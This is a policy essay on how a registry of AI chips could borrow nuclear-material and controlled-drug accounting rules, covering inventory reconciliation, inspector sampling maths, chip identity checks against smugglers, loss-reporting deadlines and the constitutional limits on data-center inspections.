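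Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips so far. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 to China in 2024. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia hasn't said how it will enforce the requirement or penalize customers who ignore it. Software can't verify chips that nobody has switched on, and Huang told the senators that customers often leave servers in their boxes for weeks or months.

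The Chip Security Act would legally require chip tracking but leave the location data with the companies. In November 2026 it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The separate Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centers. Together, the bills could address smuggling and foreign rental without requiring American universities to register their accelerators.

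TechNet instead wants to strengthen enforcement, share more intelligence with allies, and have engineers agree on technical standards before Congress requires anything. But enforcement alone would mean pursuing distributors and shell companies that import chips legally, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear. Transformer says BIS has extremely limited resources for this.

*Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* treats a cap on computing power as acceptable, on the grounds that a limit in FLOP can apply equally to every company, while a licensing agency tends to favor established firms. Someone would still have to measure each company's computing use, so a cap needs at least some reporting from large users. The essay also expresses doubt that politicians would keep such a cap neutral.

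### Questions of fact

Evidence can't settle how much privacy or commercial freedom is worth giving up for safety. But supporters of the nuclear model, supporters of the drug model and opponents of both also disagree about four questions that evidence can help to answer:

- Do counts catch losses? The nuclear model relies on regular inventories and the drug model mainly on transaction records. Gigabyte knew where it had sent its servers, and they still reached Shanghai, so the question is whether a count in Malaysia would have revealed the loss in time to matter.
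- Do holders report honestly? Both models leave most of the counting to the holders themselves. A smuggler has an obvious reason to lie, and an honest company may simply keep poor records.
- Can inspectors see what matters? They need access to unopened boxes to find missing chips, and some knowledge of customers' work to find a prohibited training run.
- Are chips enough like uranium or pills? Rules designed for a few plants with dangerous material, or for drugs that patients use up, may not suit a reusable machine with thousands of legitimate uses.

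## Can a count of chips show that none is missing?

A data center held to the NRC's standard for nuclear sites with only discrete items should find exactly as many chips in its racks as in its records. Unlike at a uranium plant, measurement error can't explain a difference. It is harder to be sure that each object in the racks is the chip listed in the records.

### Sixty missing chips

Suppose a site begins the year with 100,000 chips, receives 12,000 and removes 9,000. It should have 103,000, but its staff count 102,940, so 60 are missing.

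A regulator used to uranium might tolerate a loss of up to 0.25% of the recorded stock, or 257 chips. At half their capacity, 257 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, which MIRI's agreement would ban, in about three months.

The 0.25% in the eCFR text is a limit on measurement uncertainty, not an allowance for losses, so the site should have to explain every one of the 60 chips.

To do that, the staff need to compare lists of chips as well as totals. They find that 75 chips in the records aren't in the racks and 15 chips in the racks aren't in the records. The 15 are replacements that the maker sent for failed chips, and nobody recorded either the returns or the arrivals. The failed chips account for 15 of the 75, which leaves 60 to find. The maker's repair depot has 41 of them, and another 12 are inside servers that the company moved to its data center in another state. The staff correct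 the additions to 12,015 and the removals to 9,068, which brings the expected stock down to 102,947 and leaves seven chips missing.

Under the rules for low-significance nuclear material, a plant must reconcile its books within 60 days of starting its inventory, and either resolve any statistically significant difference or report that it can't. Sixty days would probably be enough for a data center too, since its staff would know the serial number of each missing chip and could ask the maker about it.

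A total can also be correct when chips are missing. If a manager sold 60 H100s and put 60 older chips in their place, the count would still come to 103,000. Comparing the lists would reveal the substitution, provided the staff had read the numbers on the chips themselves. They should also check where each chip is. Under the nuclear rules, an item outside its recorded location counts as an alarm, even if it is still on the site.

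### How many chips an inspector must check

An outside inspector can't examine 100,000 chips by hand. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors check that a random sample of the chips they expect to find is present. The sample size depends on how large a loss they want to detect.

Let N be the number of chips recorded, d the number missing and n the number checked. By the same reasoning as for the vault of 500 cans, the chance that all the missing chips escape the sample is about (1 − n/N)^d. If b is the chance of failure that the inspector is willing to accept, then

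n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

For a site with 100,000 recorded chips and a 5% chance of failure, the results are:

| Chips missing | Checks needed | Working time at five minutes a check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 100 | 2,950 | 246 hours |
| 10 | 25,900 | 2,158 hours |

Inspectors can detect a large theft by checking a small sample of chips, but they need a much larger sample to detect a small theft. At this site, an authority concerned only with losses of 2,800 chips or more could check about 107. An authority enforcing MIRI's limit would need to detect a loss of 17, which would require checking about 16,000. The required sample also grows with the total stock. To detect the same loss of 1,000 chips among 10 million across a whole country, inspectors would have to check about 30,000.

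The formula assumes that the inspector chooses chips at random and that the site doesn't know which ones she will choose. She must also choose them from the registry's list and then look for each one, because she could never pick a missing chip from the racks. But only checks that start from the racks can find chips that aren't on the list, so she should do some of each.

When chips are kept in servers, an inspector can easily overestimate her chance of noticing a theft. Suppose the site keeps eight chips in each server, and a thief has taken 125 complete servers, or 1,000 chips. To save time, the inspector chooses 38 servers and checks all eight chips in each. That makes 304 checks, but her chance of noticing the theft is only about 32%, because if one chip in a server is present, so are the other seven. If she chose 300 chips separately, nearly all of them would be in different servers,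 and her chance would be 95%.

The other assumption is that she can recognize a substitute. If a thief has replaced 1,000 chips with dummies and she recognizes only half of the dummies she checks, she needs about 600 checks instead of 300. If she can't recognize any of them, even checking all 100,000 chips wouldn't help.

When a sampled chip is missing, the inspector still doesn't know how many others are missing. One absence in 300 checks is consistent with about 10 missing chips or about 1,800. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to handle ambiguous findings like this. The verifier could ask for an explanation, then temporarily sample more chips at the suspicious site. If that doesn't settle the matter, it could use more intrusive methods or, in extreme cases, demand that the operator switch off its clusters during the investigation.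 Baker and colleagues point out that the cost of these investigations also gives operators a reason to keep careful records.

### Why the records drift

Chips leave data centers for many innocent reasons, and breakage is one of the most common. Operators have published a lot about failures, but their figures mostly count interruptions to training rather than chips replaced.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training job that used about 32,000 chips and had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. This is an improvement on Meta's earlier training of Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). With eight chips in a server, that is at least 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers.

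At the newer rate, a site with 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers would have about 29 interruptions a day, or about 10,500 a year. Meta's own estimate for 100,000 chips is one interruption every 18 minutes, which is 80 a day, or about 29,000 a year.

Most of these interruptions wouldn't require anyone to remove a chip. In the 32,000-chip job, about 32% of interruptions came from the chips' memory, computing circuits or other internal parts. Some of the 18% that Meta attributed to PCIe devices, the components connected to a server's main data link, also involved the chips. Other causes included bad cables, software bugs and maintenance. Memory faults were the largest single category, at 23%, but *Leto* (2026) explains that after some memory errors crash a program, the chip can run again without repair. It cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware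 resolved 22.7% of failures. In another study it cites, on 256 chips, restarting the training processes could resolve 73%.

The return flow could still be large. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. If those rates applied to whole servers, the servers that failed each month at our site would contain 2,000 to 5,000 chips. A technician who sent back a complete server because of one bad part would also send back several working chips.

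None of these figures is a count of chips replaced, which a registrar would need. If the site returned 3,000 chips a year and its staff forgot to record 2% of them, 60 chips would appear to be missing. Clerical error would therefore help hide theft, though not as well as measurement error does in a uranium plant. Unlike a gram of uranium, a missing chip can be looked up by number, so the registrar can ask the maker whether it has received that chip. The registry should require the maker to report returns independently, because a dishonest manager could otherwise record a stolen chip as a return.

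Repairs cause further errors. A technician who replaces a failed chip may install a spare and leave the paperwork until later. The number of chips in the racks stays the same, so a count wouldn't reveal the change. Technicians may also swap chips between servers to find a fault. If they don't record the swap and the company later sells one of those servers, its records will list the wrong set of eight chips as sold.

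Broken chips are also worth money to anyone who can repair them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy them at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them for use in an unmonitored facility. They also suggest that authorities monitor the chip repair trade.

An annual count alone can't track all this movement. The drug rules would be worse, because they have a pharmacy count its stock every two years and don't require a running total. At 3,000 returns a year, the staff might have to reconstruct two years' worth, or 6,000 returns, from old emails and shipping labels. The nuclear rules are a better model here because they require plants with low-significance material to know what items they have between inventories, with exceptions for small items and those that exist only briefly.

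### How an inspector knows which chip it is

A criminal case against three people associated with Super Micro, an American server maker, shows how little a printed serial number can prove. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the indictment of co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two others for allegedly diverting servers to China. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors allege that surveillance cameras filmed one of the defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, and another person using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and put them on dummy servers. They allegedly used the same dummies later to deceive Commerce Department auditors.

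Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw pleaded not guilty. His trial is set for November 2, 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Super Micro is not a defendant.

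If the allegations are true, an inspector who counted the boxes and compared their labels with a list would have found no discrepancy. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that prosecutors in a separate case accuse a man of hiring workers at a New Jersey warehouse to replace the Nvidia labels on real chips with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN." Someone searching that warehouse by label for registered Nvidia chips would have missed them.

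A number marked on the chip is harder to move than a sticker on the server, but an inspector usually has to open the server to read it. Software can read an electronic serial number without opening the server, though a cheater could alter the software to return any number. Cryptographic identity, which uses the same kind of signed reply as location verification, is stronger because nobody can produce the reply without the chip's secret key.

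| Identity check | Does it work with the power off? | How a cheat might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the server | Yes | Move the label to a dummy |
| Number marked on the chip | Yes, after opening the server | Mark the same number on another chip |
| Serial number read by software | No | Alter the software |
| Signature from a secret key | No | Extract the key and sign elsewhere |
| Numbered tamper-evident seal | Yes | Copy the seal, or open it and claim to have made a repair |

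Scher and Thiergart report that the H100 already has a secret key, but that it is unclear how well the chip protects it. They suspect that existing chips couldn't withstand attacks by the most capable governments, and they expect better-protected ones to take at least two years to develop. The present key may still be good enough against ordinary smugglers, since being able to move a sticker with a hair dryer doesn't mean being able to extract a key from inside a processor. If all the servers on display were dummies, as prosecutors allege, switching on any of them and requesting a signature would have exposed the fraud.

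Servers in storage can't sign anything until someone connects them, but seals could help. The nuclear rules allow "tamper-safing", the use of devices that clearly show whether anyone has opened a container since its contents were measured. A server maker could have all eight chips sign, close the server with a numbered seal, and enter both the chips and the seal in the registry. As long as the seal was intact, later inspectors could accept the earlier result. Scher and Thiergart caution that tamper-evident measures help to detect tampering but don't prevent it. Seals are also less useful on working servers, because technicians have to break them to make repairs. A large site could have several broken seals on any given day, so one broken by a thief might not stand out.

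A sensible system would use keys for working chips and seals for stored ones. A computer could request signatures from all 100,000 working chips every day, giving a complete count at almost no cost. Inspectors would then check a sample of chips by hand to find out whether the signatures came from chips in the building. If a thief had extracted 1,000 keys and was using them to sign from another computer, about 300 checks would have a 95% chance of revealing it.

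The registrar also has to decide which part of a chip identifies it. Accelerators usually come mounted on a circuit board, and a repairer might move a working processor to a new board with a different number. The registry should therefore track the processor, and the key that identifies the processor should be inside it. If the key were in a separate component, someone could send the processor to China and leave that component behind to respond to the registry's checks.

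### Chips sold before the registry began

The inventory formula begins with last year's reconciled count, but in the first year there isn't one. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips when the registry opens and declares only 98,000. As long as it leaves the other 2,000 out of every later count, its inventory difference will be zero every year. A sample drawn from the registry's list won't reveal them either, because they aren't on it.

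Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. A common counting date, like the one the DEA sets when it adds a drug to a schedule, would prevent a company from showing the same 5,000 chips to inspectors in Ohio one week and in Texas the next. But someone would still have to check that the counts companies declare are accurate.

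Scher and colleagues would check the chip counts that companies declare against the previous few years of sales records from chip designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. A company that had bought 10,000 chips from Nvidia but declared 9,400 would have to explain the other 600. Some would have failed and others would have gone to new owners, whom the authorities could question. The authorities would be able to trace some chips only as far as a reseller that had closed or kept no records.

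They would register the largest clusters first because those could complete a prohibited training run soonest. Their deadlines closely match the time each cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline for registration | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

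(These times assume 10^15 useful operations a second from each chip. At half that rate, they double.)

Inspecting large facilities first also makes sense because Scher and colleagues expect relatively few of them to hold most of the chips, so inspectors could cover most of the stock quickly. But a staggered schedule gives owners time to move chips from large sites to small ones that the authorities won't reach for months. Scher and colleagues would therefore send personnel to the major data centers on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips, and use aerial surveillance.

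Clusters of fewer than about 1,000 chips are much harder to find, because satellites are little help and domestic authorities can rely less on sales records. Scher and colleagues propose paying owners to hand over their chips or move them to monitored facilities, and using sting operations to catch people trading in secret. They also propose firmware updates that let existing chips report their location. Bundling these with security fixes would encourage owners to install them, though an owner with something to hide could still refuse.

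Smuggled chips are the largest known gap. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Many of these chips would appear in the makers' sales records, but under the name of a shell company or a buyer in another country. The registrar should enter them anyway, with the last known buyer and a note that nobody has seen them. If the registrar left them out, they would be missing from the accounts before the first count.

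Every opening entry should also record the evidence for it, such as a signature from the chip, an inspector's visit, a sales record or only the owner's word. Inspectors could then take larger samples where the evidence was weakest. Repairs would later expose some of the false declarations. When one of the company's 2,000 undeclared chips failed, the company would have to throw it away or send it to a maker that would find no entry for its number.

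## What must be reported as lost, and how soon

In the earlier example, the staff of a large data center found all but seven of 60 missing chips. A plant that lost seven cans of plutonium would have to notify the NRC within an hour, while a pharmacy that was seven tablets short might only have to note the shortage in its own records.

### An hour for plutonium, a business day for pills

The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* requires licensees to report a loss, a theft, or an attempted theft or diversion within one hour of discovering it. The rule has the same one-gram threshold as the NRC's annual reports. Enrichment plants must also report any unauthorized enrichment within an hour of discovering it.

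The rule exempts inventory differences because a plant that measures loose uranium would otherwise have to call after almost every count. Fuel and enrichment plants instead send the NRC their results within 60 days of starting the inventory, or within 45 days for Category I plants.

Category I plants must also explain any accounting alarm within a period set in their control plans. If a plant can't do so in time, NRC's *Alarm resolution* requires it to telephone the agency within 24 hours, or by the next workday if a weekend or holiday intervenes. The plant doesn't have to call if it has found a clerical error that clearly caused the alarm.

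One-hour reports are rare, averaging three a year for the whole industry, according to an NRC filing about its paperwork requirements. Licensees usually find the cause in less than a week, and it is typically a mistake, such as a transposed number or an item left off the list. About once a year, a loss needs more investigation, and the licensee must submit a detailed report and a plan of action.

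The DEA receives tens of thousands of loss reports a year and allows more time. A registrant must notify the local DEA office in writing within one business day of discovering a theft or significant loss, then submit a detailed report, Form 106, within 45 days. Some commenters called the first notice redundant, but the DEA kept it so that investigators could act at once. A registrant who learns that there was no theft or significant loss needn't file the form, according to the Federal Register's *Reports by Registrants of Theft or Significant Loss of Controlled Substances* (2005), so a false alarm creates little work for the registrant.

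| What the holder discovers | First notice | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, theft or attempted theft of nuclear material | One hour | Detailed report if the loss needs more investigation |
| Category I accounting alarm that the plant can't explain in time | 24 hours after the approved period ends | Depends on the case |
| Nuclear inventory difference | None within the hour | 45 or 60 days after the inventory starts |
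| Drug theft or significant loss | One business day | 45 days |
| Minor drug discrepancy | None | A note in the registrant's own records |

### When a drug loss is significant

A drug registrant must report every theft, even if somebody has already recovered the drugs and caught the thief. A supplier must also report everything that its carrier loses in transit. Other losses require a report only if they are significant. The DEA has declined to set a number, because a quantity that is trivial for a manufacturer could be serious for a pharmacy. According to the Federal Register, registrants should consider at least these factors:

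- how much is missing, in relation to the type of business
- which drugs are missing
- whether the loss can be linked to particular people's access or to unusual activities
- whether there is a pattern of losses, whether they look random, and what came of efforts to resolve them
- whether the missing drugs are likely candidates for diversion
- local trends and other signs that somebody might divert them

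The University of Minnesota's *When to Use Form 106 to Report a Theft or Loss* reproduces DEA guidance that registrants should report when in doubt, and that a continuing pattern of small losses is always significant.

Most of these factors would suit chips, but the first would not. A cloud company with 100,000 chips might consider a loss of 320, about 0.3% of its stock, insignificant. Those chips could do just as much computing for a thief as 320 taken from a university with only 400. A chip registry should therefore judge a loss by the missing computing power, regardless of the size of the business.

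Chip owners who share a building would also need to know which of them must report. A commenter asked the DEA the same question about clinics where several doctors are registered separately. The agency answered that each doctor should keep separate stock and records, and that everyone whose stock is affected must report. Many data centers house servers for several companies. Without a similar rule, each company could assume that the building's operator had reported the loss.

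### How many missing chips are enough for a prohibited run

The IAEA bases its inspection intervals on two estimates. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the agency can't rule out the possibility of making a bomb. The conversion time is how long it would take to turn that material into weapon components. According to the agency's glossary, as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time to detect a diversion should roughly match the conversion time. The agency cautiously assumes that the country already has the necessary facilities, has tested its processes and has built the rest of the bomb. It may accept slower detection in a country where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material.

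The same reasoning works for chips. Assume that the thief already has a building with enough power, a fast network, the training software and the data. The only remaining delay is the training itself. If C is the training limit in operations, r the number of operations a chip can perform per second, u the fraction of that capacity that goes to useful work, and t the time in seconds before anyone notices the loss, then the number of chips needed to reach the limit is

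N = C / (r × u × t)

For an H100, r is about 10^15. This time we will assume that 40% of its capacity is useful, slightly less than the half assumed earlier, because large runs lose more time to communication and breakdowns. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds. To reach 10^26 operations in that time, a thief needs

10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips

If nobody notices for a year, about 8,000 are enough.

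The numbers are much smaller under the limits in MIRI's draft agreement. Besides the two limits described earlier, Scher and colleagues set one of 10^23 for further training of models that existed before the agreement, because many powerful models are already public and a developer could improve one without starting from scratch.

| Time before anyone notices | 10^26 operations | 10^24 (MIRI's ban) | 10^23 (further training of an old model) | 10^22 (approval required) |
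|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 410,000 chips | 4,100 | 410 | 41 |
| 30 days | 96,000 | 960 | 96 | 10 |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 320 | 32 | 4 |
| 1 year | 7,900 | 79 | 8 | 1 |

The acceptable loss is inversely proportional to the time it takes to notice. Suppose a thief takes chips the day after an annual count, and the staff spend 60 days reconciling the next count before they report the loss. The thief has 425 days, enough to perform 10^24 operations with 68 chips. If the registry checked every chip electronically once a week and the holder reported any missing chips within three days, the thief would have at most 10 days and would need about 2,900 chips to perform the same number of operations.

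Almost all of this difference comes from how often the holder checks. Reporting after an hour instead of a business day would hardly affect a training run that had already been going for months. Scher and colleagues propose that countries update their chip registers every 90 days. Between updates, 320 stolen chips could complete a run that their proposed agreement bans, so the inspectors they want in every monitored facility would have to notice the theft sooner.

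A quick report is more useful against smuggling. A cargo plane can fly from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong in about four hours, so a stolen shipment could be out of reach by the next business day. The rules for the more dangerous radioactive sources are a good model. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of events*, a licensee that discovers a break-in and theft must tell local law enforcement immediately and the NRC within four hours. A chip holder who finds an empty truck should likewise call the police first, then give the registrar the serial numbers so that customs officers can look for the chips.

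The chip numbers would also need regular revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that trend continued and the authorities lowered the training limit to match, the 90-day figure of 320 chips would fall to about 12 after three years.

### Small losses in many places

A thief could collect chips from many holders. If forty data centers each lost one eight-chip server, the 320 chips would be enough to reach 10^24 operations in 90 days, and none of the forty companies would see a pattern.

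The chips might not need to be in one place afterwards either, if training across distant sites improves as Scher and Thiergart expect. They think a country could probably hide clusters of about 5,000 chips, since each would need only about 6 megawatts, which many existing data centers have. Seven such clusters could reach 10^26 operations in about 83 days, if communication between them caused no delay.

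Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, make the same point about chips that the authorities haven't found, which matter if their combined computing power exceeds the limit. They cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. If one in 10,000 disappeared each year, about 2,000 would be missing after the first year. Used together, they would take almost four years to reach 10^26 operations, but about two weeks to reach 10^24. New thefts would also add to any stock already hidden, so someone with 300 undeclared chips would need only 20 more to reach MIRI's limit within 90 days.

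The drug rules handle minor discrepancies badly because they leave them in each registrant's files, where the DEA can't add them up. A chip registry should require holders to report every chip they can't find. This would be impractical for uranium dust, but recording a missing chip would take only one line in a database. The registrar could then respond to the total. It might ask a few questions about seven missing chips, while a sudden rise across one region would justify an investigation.

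Holders would also have to report any missing chips they recovered. The DEA doesn't require registrants to report recovered drugs, and it warns that a reported loss doesn't necessarily mean illicit use. Leaving out recoveries may not matter much for comparing thefts from year to year, but a registrar who kept counting recovered chips as missing would soon have a misleading total.

### When does a holder discover a loss?

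The one-hour deadline for reporting lost nuclear material and the one-business-day deadline for controlled substances both start at discovery. If a chip registry used the same rule, a company that never counts its chips might never have to report one missing. Even an honest company could be unsure when it discovered a loss. Suppose a technician can't find a chip on Monday, her manager finishes searching the building on Thursday, and the maker confirms a week later that nobody returned it. The DEA has acknowledged since 2005 that discovery happens in stages, but in 2023 it still hadn't defined "discovery" and left the question to a future rule.

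The NRC's procedure for accounting alarms is a better starting point for chips because the time limit doesn't depend on when the plant decides that something is lost. Under a chip law, the time limit could start when a chip is missing from its recorded place at a count or stops responding to electronic checks. The holder might then have seven days to find it and one more to report it. If enough chips were missing to be dangerous under the formula, or there were signs of a break-in, the holder would have to report at once.

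A search is also more likely to succeed if it starts early. The NRC (1995) argues that timely detection makes alarms easier to resolve and lost material easier to recover. For example, a technician who moved a chip a week ago will probably remember where she put it.

The report form should let the holder say it doesn't know what happened. CVS Health, a large pharmacy chain, asked the DEA to restore "unknown" as a category on Form 106. The agency refused because it wanted accurate information. But a holder forced to choose between theft and accident without evidence can only guess, and a guess would make the registry less accurate.

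### Getting holders to report

A reporting deadline won't make a manager who has sold the chips himself report them missing. He knows when they left, but he has reason to hide it. Either someone else has to provide the information, or hiding the loss has to be riskier for him than admitting it.

The cheapest remedy is to match the seller's report with the buyer's. This would reveal theft by a carrier, and it would reveal a short delivery even if neither company wanted to raise the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten expect theft in transit to become easier as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, which is a good reason to copy the rule that suppliers report all in-transit losses. But matching works only when chips are supposed to move. It can't reveal a theft after both sides have correctly reported the delivery, or a false sale that both sides have agreed to report.

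Penalties for silence can reach those cases, but only if the holder expects someone to find out. Let F be the cost of reporting a loss, S the cost if an inspector discovers that the holder concealed it, and p the chance of that happening. A holder who cares only about money will report if

F < p × S

Suppose a site with 100,000 chips has carelessly lost 60, and inspectors check 300 at random. They have about a one-in-six chance of finding at least one missing. To deter concealment, the penalty would have to be more than six times the cost of reporting the loss. The Controlled Substances Act already allows penalties for failing to report a drug loss, but a chip law would have to set its fines based on the chance of detection.

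This creates a problem for Belfield's chain of custody, which makes the latest recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip. That rule encourages companies to secure their chips, but a company that will be held responsible even if it reports a missing chip has less reason to report it, especially if inspectors are unlikely to notice.

Leniency for prompt disclosure would reduce F. The law could waive most of the fine for a careless holder who reported within the deadline, and charge the full amount if an inspector found the loss first. The waiver shouldn't cover anyone who took part in the diversion, or a manager could sell 60 chips, report a burglary and keep the money. A company also shouldn't be able to use the waiver every year. The DEA's treatment of repeated small losses would be a useful model, since a third reported burglary in the same building should prompt an investigation.

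Whistleblowers can expose a holder whose management is involved in the scheme. Scher and colleagues would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and their families from retaliation, void any confidentiality agreement that prevents reporting, and offer asylum if necessary. They rate whistleblower programs as very useful for checking on other countries, but only somewhat useful for finding chips at home, where the authorities have other sources. The draft mentions incentives but doesn't set an amount. At about $31,000 a chip, 320 stolen H100s are worth about $10 million, so a 10% reward would be about $1 million. That could persuade a technician who noticed an empty rack to report it, and investigators could easily check the tip by asking to see the chips listed for that rack.

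Scher and colleagues expect people to come forward partly because they think governments would sign such an agreement only if concern about AI was already widespread. A registry meant to stop smuggling couldn't count on that concern, so it would have to rely more on financial rewards. These would work better against large operations than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. A secret site with 320 chips might need only a handful of staff, and the organizer could pay each of them more than the reward.

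## When inspectors may enter and what they can establish

A technician's tip about an empty rack is useful only if an inspector can see the rack before someone fills it. Companies that hold nuclear material accept inspection as a condition of their license, so an NRC inspector can usually enter without delay. A DEA investigator normally needs the owner's consent or a warrant.

### Entering a uranium plant or a pharmacy

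The basic nuclear rule is section 70.55 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Inspections* (2014). At all reasonable times, a licensee must let the NRC inspect its special nuclear material and any building where it uses, produces or stores the material. It must also show the NRC its records on reasonable notice.

The accounting rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Enforcement* repeat this and add duties for particular sites. A plant that makes or processes reactor fuel must, on request, give inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear them. An inspector assigned to the plant has the same access as a regular employee once she has shown identification and passed the usual security and radiation controls. At a site with a Category I quantity of unirradiated material, the company must not tell its staff that a safeguards inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks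 it to.

According to the NRC, its accounting inspectors typically make routine visits every six to twelve months, and the agency can send a special team after a reported loss or other unusual event. If a company kept inspectors out, the NRC could seek a court order or a civil penalty, or revoke the license, and a willful violation can be a crime.

The drug rules make it easier for owners to refuse inspection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative Inspections*, a DEA investigator must state her purpose, show her credentials and hand over a written notice of inspection. She can do this at the door, so the owner needn't get any advance warning. The owner may then consent, if possible by signing a statement in front of two witnesses, and may withdraw consent at any time during the visit.

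If the owner refuses, the investigator can ask a judge for an administrative warrant. She must state when the DEA last inspected the premises, or that it never has, but she doesn't need evidence of a crime. Anyone who obstructs her after she gets the warrant commits an offense and risks arrest.

A Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) inspector doesn't need a warrant in an emergency, or to inspect a business that is applying for its first registration. She can also obtain records with an administrative subpoena, an order that the agency issues itself. Supervisory diversion investigators have been able to sign these subpoenas since May 2026 (DEA, 2026).

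A chip registrar could usefully copy the exception for first registrations and inspect each new data center before any chips arrived. The right to withdraw consent would be more of a problem, because a manager could show an inspector nine rooms and refuse to open the tenth, and the chips in it might be gone before she returned with a warrant. The law could forbid the company to ship anything out until she returned.

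### Would a data center inspection need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court allows inspectors to search businesses in "closely regulated" industries without a warrant if the law sets proper limits. The DEA's regulations leave room for such searches, since they require a warrant only where the Constitution does. Three Supreme Court decisions suggest how judges might treat data centers.

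In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), a federal workplace safety inspector asked to see the working areas of a plumbing and electrical company in Idaho. The owner turned him away because he had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the owner. Congress had authorized inspections of workplaces across the economy, and the Court refused to treat an ordinary employer like someone who had chosen to sell liquor or guns. But the warrant it required was easy to get. The agency didn't have to suspect the company of a violation, provided it had picked the company under a general plan based on neutral criteria. It could also get the warrant without telling the owner, so the visit could still be a surprise.

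In New York v. Burger (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless search of a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars. Police officers asked for the junkyard's license and its record of vehicles, and the owner had neither. The officers then checked identification numbers on the vehicles and parts and found that some were stolen. The Court held that the government may search a closely regulated business without a warrant if it has a substantial interest in regulating the industry and needs such searches to do so. The law must also give owners notice of inspections and must limit when, where and what officers may search. A chip inspector would do much the same job as these officers, comparing numbers on equipment with a list.

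Los Angeles v. Patel (2015) is less helpful to a registrar. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the requirement to show the register because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. It held that hotels were not closely regulated, even though they needed licenses and had to follow many rules. It had recognized only four such industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards), and it saw nothing in running a hotel that posed a clear and significant risk to the public.

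Like a hotel, a cloud company rents out space temporarily and keeps a list of its customers. Its lawyers would argue that most data centers do harmless work, such as storing photographs and running payrolls, and that the government has never inspected them closely. The government could cite Donovan v. Dewey, a 1981 case about mines, in which the Court said that a new industry could qualify and gave nuclear power as an example. The government would have a better chance if the law covered only large AI facilities, licensed them, and stated how often inspectors would come. Even then it might lose, because judges would have to accept that training AI poses a danger that running a hotel does not. No court has decided the question, since the United States has no such law.

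The NRC's position is stronger because nuclear material began as government property, and companies that entered the business later knew they would be inspected. A chip law would impose inspection on businesses that already exist.

Lawmakers could avoid most of the uncertainty by requiring warrants from the start. This would add little burden, because choosing sites at random is the sort of neutral plan that Barlow's allows, and a judge could sign the warrant before the inspector set out. For customer lists, they could use a subpoena that the company may challenge before it has to comply, which would satisfy Patel.

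Warrants would matter more under MIRI's limit of sixteen chips, because that many fit in two servers, which someone could keep in a garage, and courts protect homes more strongly than businesses.

Plan A would also send Chinese inspectors into American data centers. A treaty can't override the Constitution, so these visits would need a lawful basis too. The Chemical Weapons Convention raised the same problem because it lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. Under the American law that implements it, the government asks the company for consent and seeks an administrative warrant if the company refuses.

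### An inspection in Ohio

Suppose an inspector is going to visit a data center in Ohio with 16,000 registered H100s in 2,000 servers. Before the visit, she downloads the registry's list for the site and the reports from sellers and repair depots. She picks 300 chips at random and tells nobody which ones.

When the inspector arrives, she asks for a copy of the company's records as they stand that morning, so she can see any corrections the staff make later. She also has them hold all outgoing shipments until she has finished. Then she walks the racks with a floor plan and compares the servers with the list. She notes empty spaces and servers that shouldn't be there, and has the staff open any boxes in the storeroom.

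Next, she requests a signature from each of the 300 chips in her sample. In case somebody has extracted the keys, she also has technicians open the servers to confirm that the chips are inside. If 160 of the site's chips are missing, she has about a 95% chance of noticing.

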